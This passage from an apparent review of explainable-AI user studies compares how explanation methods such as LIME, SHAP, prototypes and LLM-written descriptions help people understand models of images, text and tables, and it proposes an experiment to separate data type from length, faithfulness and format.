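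A display could reserve one place for the largest factor that doctors can treat, and add a line summarizing the factors it leaves out. For the patient with a 31% risk, the three largest scores add up to +11 points and the other 37 to +2. That small total might consist of 37 negligible effects, or of +12 points from some factors and −10 from others. In the second case, a line such as "37 other factors: +12 and −10" would take a few seconds to read and give the doctor a reason to open the full list.

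## Comparing images, text and tables directly

Most of the experiments so far used a single data type, and they also differed in tasks, readers and methods. Three studies covered several data types in one design, but one measured prediction, one preference and one self-rated understanding.

### Predicting models of text and tables

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations helped people predict two neural networks. One rated sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative, with 80.9% accuracy. The other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with 83.5% accuracy. The explanations came from five methods:

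- LIME, limited to five features
- Anchors rules
- prototypes, which showed a similar stored example and the features that made it similar
- a path of small edits leading to a counterfactual, with the model's score after each edit
- a combination of the other four

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Ten returned for another test with different data and a different method. After exclusions, there were 39 tests and 2,166 predictions, or about four tests for each combination of method and data type.

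In the forward simulation test, students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case with the model's output and predicted its output for an altered version, both before and after seeing an explanation of the original. The model was wrong on half of the test cases, so students who labeled every review correctly instead of predicting the model's output would have scored 50%.

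The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, once participants had explanations. The text and table columns combine both tests, while the last two columns combine both data types. Bold marks changes that were significant at the 5% level.

| Explanation | Text | Tables | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
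| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Path to a counterfactual | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Before they saw explanations, participants predicted 62.7% of outputs correctly for text and 70.7% for tables. LIME clearly improved their predictions only for tables, and prototypes clearly did so only in the counterfactual test, where participants saw the explanation next to the case in question. The prototype method is itself a neural network, so participants who saw prototypes were probably predicting a different model from the one the others predicted.

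The data do not establish that LIME works better on tables than on text. Its gain is 10.3 points larger on tables, but combining the margins of error for the two gains gives a margin of about 13 points either way. The results table also contains 20 changes, so about one would pass the 5% threshold by chance even if no explanation had any effect. Hase and Bansal advise caution because their margins are wide.

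One example suggests why text might be harder. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but rated an altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. Even with explanations, only 7 of 13 answers were right. Anchors gave "bittersweet" as the only condition for the positive rating, which doesn't help once "teary" has replaced it. LIME gave tiny weights to five words, so its explanation didn't suggest that the rating would flip. In a census record, by contrast, a changed age is a new value in a field the reader has seen in every earlier record.

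The alterations may also have made the text questions harder. No reviewer would write "vibrant with devoid events", and many of the altered sentences were similarly odd. Harder questions could lower the scores for text even if the explanations were just as good.

Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model had reached its output. LIME and the combined display got the highest ratings for both data types, although the combined display hardly changed accuracy on tables. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction for text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points for tables. These ranges give no evidence of a link between ratings and accuracy, but they don't rule out a modest one.

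### Choosing between explanations

Preferences varied with the data type in a much larger study by Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020). They showed 455 people on Mechanical Turk an input, a neural network's prediction and two explanations, and asked which explanation was better. The 4,970 answers covered photographs, tweets, one-second recordings of spoken words, and electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity.

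| Data | Most popular explanation | Chosen when on offer | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Examples | 89.6% | LIME, Anchors, SHAP, gradient maps, Grad-CAM++ |
| Tweets, positive or negative | LIME | 70.4% | Anchors, SHAP, examples |
| Spoken words | Examples | 70.9% | SHAP, gradient maps, Grad-CAM++ |
| ECGs | Examples | 84.8% | SHAP, gradient maps, Grad-CAM++ |

Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that marks smaller areas. To find the examples, a program recorded the responses of the network's last convolutional layer to the input and to each training case. It treated each set of responses as a vector and chose the training cases whose vectors were closest in direction to the input's.

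Similarity is easy to recognise in photographs but may be harder to see in tweets. For a tweet about cooking with a stepfather, the example tweets were about jogging with a mother, shopping with a best friend and a glee club party. All are cheerful, but a reader has to work out what they have in common. LIME instead colours the words in the original tweet. Its display also included a label with the predicted sentiment, which may have made it more appealing.

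The alternatives in the last column differed by data type. The researchers did not offer LIME for sound or ECGs because it was difficult to adapt. They also left out tabular data, reasoning that people usually model it with linear formulas or decision trees rather than neural networks. The study's results therefore cannot be used to rank explanations for patient records.

NeurIPS accepted *How Can I Explain This to You?* in 2020 and published the reviews. One reviewer pointed out that the study's question never defined "better". Another doubted that lay people could judge explanations of ECGs, and asked whether a sharper SHAP display or different colours would have changed the ranking. A third argued that the study measured which explanations people agree with, and suggested having them predict the model's output instead, with a control group that saw no explanations.

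That last suggestion reflects the main weakness of preference data, which is that a preference can't be wrong. Suppose a classifier recognises aeroplanes by the blue sky around them. A heatmap highlighting the sky would be faithful, but many people would prefer to see three other photographs of aeroplanes. They would then expect the classifier to recognise an aeroplane in a hangar. A prediction test would reveal this mistake, whereas a preference test would record only that they liked the photographs. Preferences can still show which explanations people are willing to look at, which matters because an explanation is useless if everybody skips it.

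### Adding a description to a chart

A more recent study covered images, text and tables, but measured only how people felt about the explanations. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven explanation charts. One was a heatmap of a circuit board with a suspected defect, one highlighted words in a biography to explain a prediction of the person's job, and five explained models of tabular data. Everyone saw all seven charts alone and with a description written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a large language model. Half saw the versions with descriptions first.

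With descriptions, participants' average rating of the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a scale of 1 to 5, and their trust in the predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01. In the first row of the table below, the ratings without descriptions for text and tables are calculated from the reported averages. The third row shows each gain divided by the difference between the starting rating and the maximum of 5.

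| | Image (1 chart) | Tables (5 charts) | Text (1 chart) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated understanding without a description | 3.37 | 3.55 | 4.17 |
| Gain with a description | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Gain as a share of the possible gain | 32% | 24% | 23% |
| Gain in trust | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The gain in understanding was nearly three times as large for the image as for the text, but the differences between data types were not statistically significant (p = 0.10). People already rated the highlighted biography highly, so a description could not raise the rating as much. As a share of the possible gain, the gains for text and tables were almost equal.

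With only one image (a circuit board) and one text (a biography), a difference in ratings could come from the subject matter as well as the data type. Within tables, the kind of chart also seemed to matter. Averaged over both conditions, people rated their understanding at 3.90 for a SHAP chart of one patient's risk and 3.32 for a SHAP chart that summarised a whole factory dataset. That difference of 0.58 is nearly as large as the 0.63 between the biography and the circuit board.

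The circuit-board description also included information that wasn't in the heatmap, namely that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. Truss and colleagues still found an overall gain when they left out the scenarios with performance figures, but this doesn't show how much the figures contributed to the gain for the image.

Most participants probably did not read this description in full. It has about 190 words, which would take about 48 seconds to read at 238 words a minute. The median time on that page, including the time to enter the ratings, was 14.8 seconds, slightly less than without the description. Participants may have found the one sentence they needed, or the presence of fluent text may have made them feel that they understood. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that an illusion of understanding could explain their results, and recommend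 that future studies test comprehension and error detection.

### Does the data type decide which trade-off matters?

Separate studies suggest that explanations tend to fail for different reasons in each data type. Heatmaps often fail because they show where to look but not what matters there. Highlighted words often fail because readers supply their own meaning, and short lists of measurements often fail because they omit something important. If the data type causes these differences, designers of image explanations should name what matters in the image before they worry about length, while designers of table explanations should first check what a short list omits. The three direct comparisons do not test whether the data type is the cause, because none of them varied length and faithfulness separately for each data type.

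One possible reason for the pattern is that the parts of the input differ in how much they mean on their own. A pixel means nothing by itself, a word has some meaning but depends on the words around it, and "blood pressure" is a complete label. But how meaningful the parts are also varies within a data type. In a table, "GTP" means little to most patients, and in a photo, a patch of snow is easy to name while the relevant detail of a fox's ear is not. In the experiment by Colin and colleagues, Grad-CAM maps helped people predict the outputs of one image classifier but not another.

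Text explanations may also fail because readers can do the task themselves, since people can rely on their own answer more easily for a movie review than for laboratory results. But explanations also failed to improve guesses about fake hotel reviews in the experiment by Arora and colleagues, and people are bad at detecting those, so this is probably not the only reason.

Text and images may also depend more than tables on how their parts combine. The meaning of "not bad" depends on both words, and an ear in an image is an arrangement of pixels. On patient records, additive models sometimes predict as well as complex ones. But even for the fake-review model that had no interactions, explanations did not significantly help people guess its answers.

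The fake-review results also suggest that explanations may help more when the same parts recur from case to case. Every census record has an age and an occupation, so what a reader learns from 16 explained records applies directly to the next one, whereas each review contains new words. This would fit the success of the reusable list of cue words, and of heatmaps that repeatedly drew attention to snow in photographs. If so, data type is only a rough guide to how much explanations help. Reports written in standard phrases might behave like tables, and a table with thousands of genes might behave like text. None of these studies tested this idea directly.

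There are also rival explanations that have nothing to do with the data:

- **Task.** A model with two possible outputs is easier to predict by guessing than one with ten, and some models follow simpler rules than others.
- **Expertise.** Many of the table studies recruited clinicians, while most of the studies of highlighted words recruited crowd workers. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by recruiting similar students for both data types, but students who have taken statistics may find a table of weights especially familiar.
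- **Method.** Grad-CAM was designed for images and TreeSHAP for models that mostly use tables, so a comparison of typical explanations is also a comparison of algorithms.
- **Format.** Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation User Interfaces*, distinguish generating an explanation from presenting it, and the same scores may lead to different mistakes when shown as colours, bars or a sentence.
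- **Measure.** The study of 39 nurses and physicians collected ratings and changes in ranking, while the main heatmap experiment asked people to predict outputs. Some of the apparent differences between tables and images may be differences between liking an explanation and learning from it.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

Truss and colleagues did not test every combination of data type, method and task, because some combinations are unrealistic and the study would have been tiring. Artificial cases would avoid the problem of unrealistic combinations. For example, each case could be an invented insect with eight traits, such as long legs or striped wings, and a model could classify it as "safe" or "venomous" from those traits. Participants could see the insect as a drawing, a short description or a row of a table. Only the data type would change, while the model, the correct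 explanation and the number of relevant parts would stay the same.

Each participant would work with one data type and one format. All three data types can use colour (on parts of the drawing, words or table cells), a bar chart of named traits, or a sentence, which gives nine groups. Within each group, the researchers would vary two further things independently:

- **Length:** the explanation covers two traits or six.
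- **Faithfulness:** its scores match the model exactly, or the researchers swap some of them between traits.

After studying explained cases, participants would predict the model's output for new insects, this time without explanations. They would also rate their understanding and try to spot the model's errors, using a reference guide to tell which insects are venomous. A control group for each data type would see the same cases and outputs without explanations.

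If the claim about trade-offs is right, the effect of length or faithfulness should depend on the data type. For example, going from two traits to six might improve predictions by 10 points for tables but not at all for drawings, while swapping scores might worsen predictions equally for both. If length and faithfulness had similar effects for all three data types, the data type alone would not explain the pattern in the earlier studies. If the results depended mainly on whether the explanations used colour, bars or sentences, format would be the better explanation.

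Such simple cases leave out some of the natural differences between images, text and tables, so later rounds would have to restore them one at a time:

| Possible cause | Change to the experiment |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the parts | Replace familiar traits with unfamiliar shapes, made-up words or coded columns |
| Ability to do the task | Teach half the participants which insects are really venomous before they study the model |
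| Combination of parts | Add a pair of traits that matters only when both are present |
| Recurrence | Draw each insect's traits from a pool of 200 instead of using the same eight |

If drawing traits from a large pool made explanations equally unhelpful for all three data types, how often traits recur would be a better guide for designers than the data type. A final round could use real patients who each have an X-ray, a written report and a table of blood results, and the same doctors could judge all three. The three data types would still need different models, but researchers could choose models with similar accuracy and apply LIME to each.

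The experiment would need to be much larger than Hase and Bansal's, which used 369 predictions to compare LIME on text and tables. Judging by their margins of error, researchers would need about three and a half times as much data to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, and about 14 times as much for a difference of 5 points. More predictions from the same few students would not be enough, because results also vary between people and between test cases.
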